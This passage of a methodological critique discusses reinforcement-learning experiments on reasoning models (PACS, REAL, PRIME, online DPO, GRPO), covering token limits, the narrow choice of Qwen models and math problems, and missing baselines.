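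The 8,192-token limit in the PACS and REAL experiments may also affect the size of the gains. *Rewards as Labels* lists the untrained 1.5B model at 18.1% on AIME 2024, whereas Cui and colleagues list the same model at 28.8%. A shorter limit could explain the difference, because reasoning models often write long solutions and a truncated solution has no final answer. Some of the improvement from training may then come from learning to finish within the limit, which would help every method, but not necessarily equally.

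The experiments on all three methods also used mainly Qwen models and mathematics problems. The DeepSeek models in the REAL experiments are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, and PRIME's main model is Qwen2.5-Math. PRIME's comparison with VinePPO, which trains on outcome rewards alone, used a model from a different family but omitted RLOO, the outcome-reward baseline in PRIME's main experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues compared online DPO with GRPO on a Llama model, so their results are hard to combine with those for the three methods.

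Neither the PACS nor the REAL experiments include online DPO. This is a serious omission for PACS, because its loss is identical to DPO's for a pair of responses and differs only in how it combines larger groups. Running online DPO on the same Qwen3 models would show whether the gains over GRPO come from classifying each response or from using a log-ratio whose weights shrink as the policy learns.
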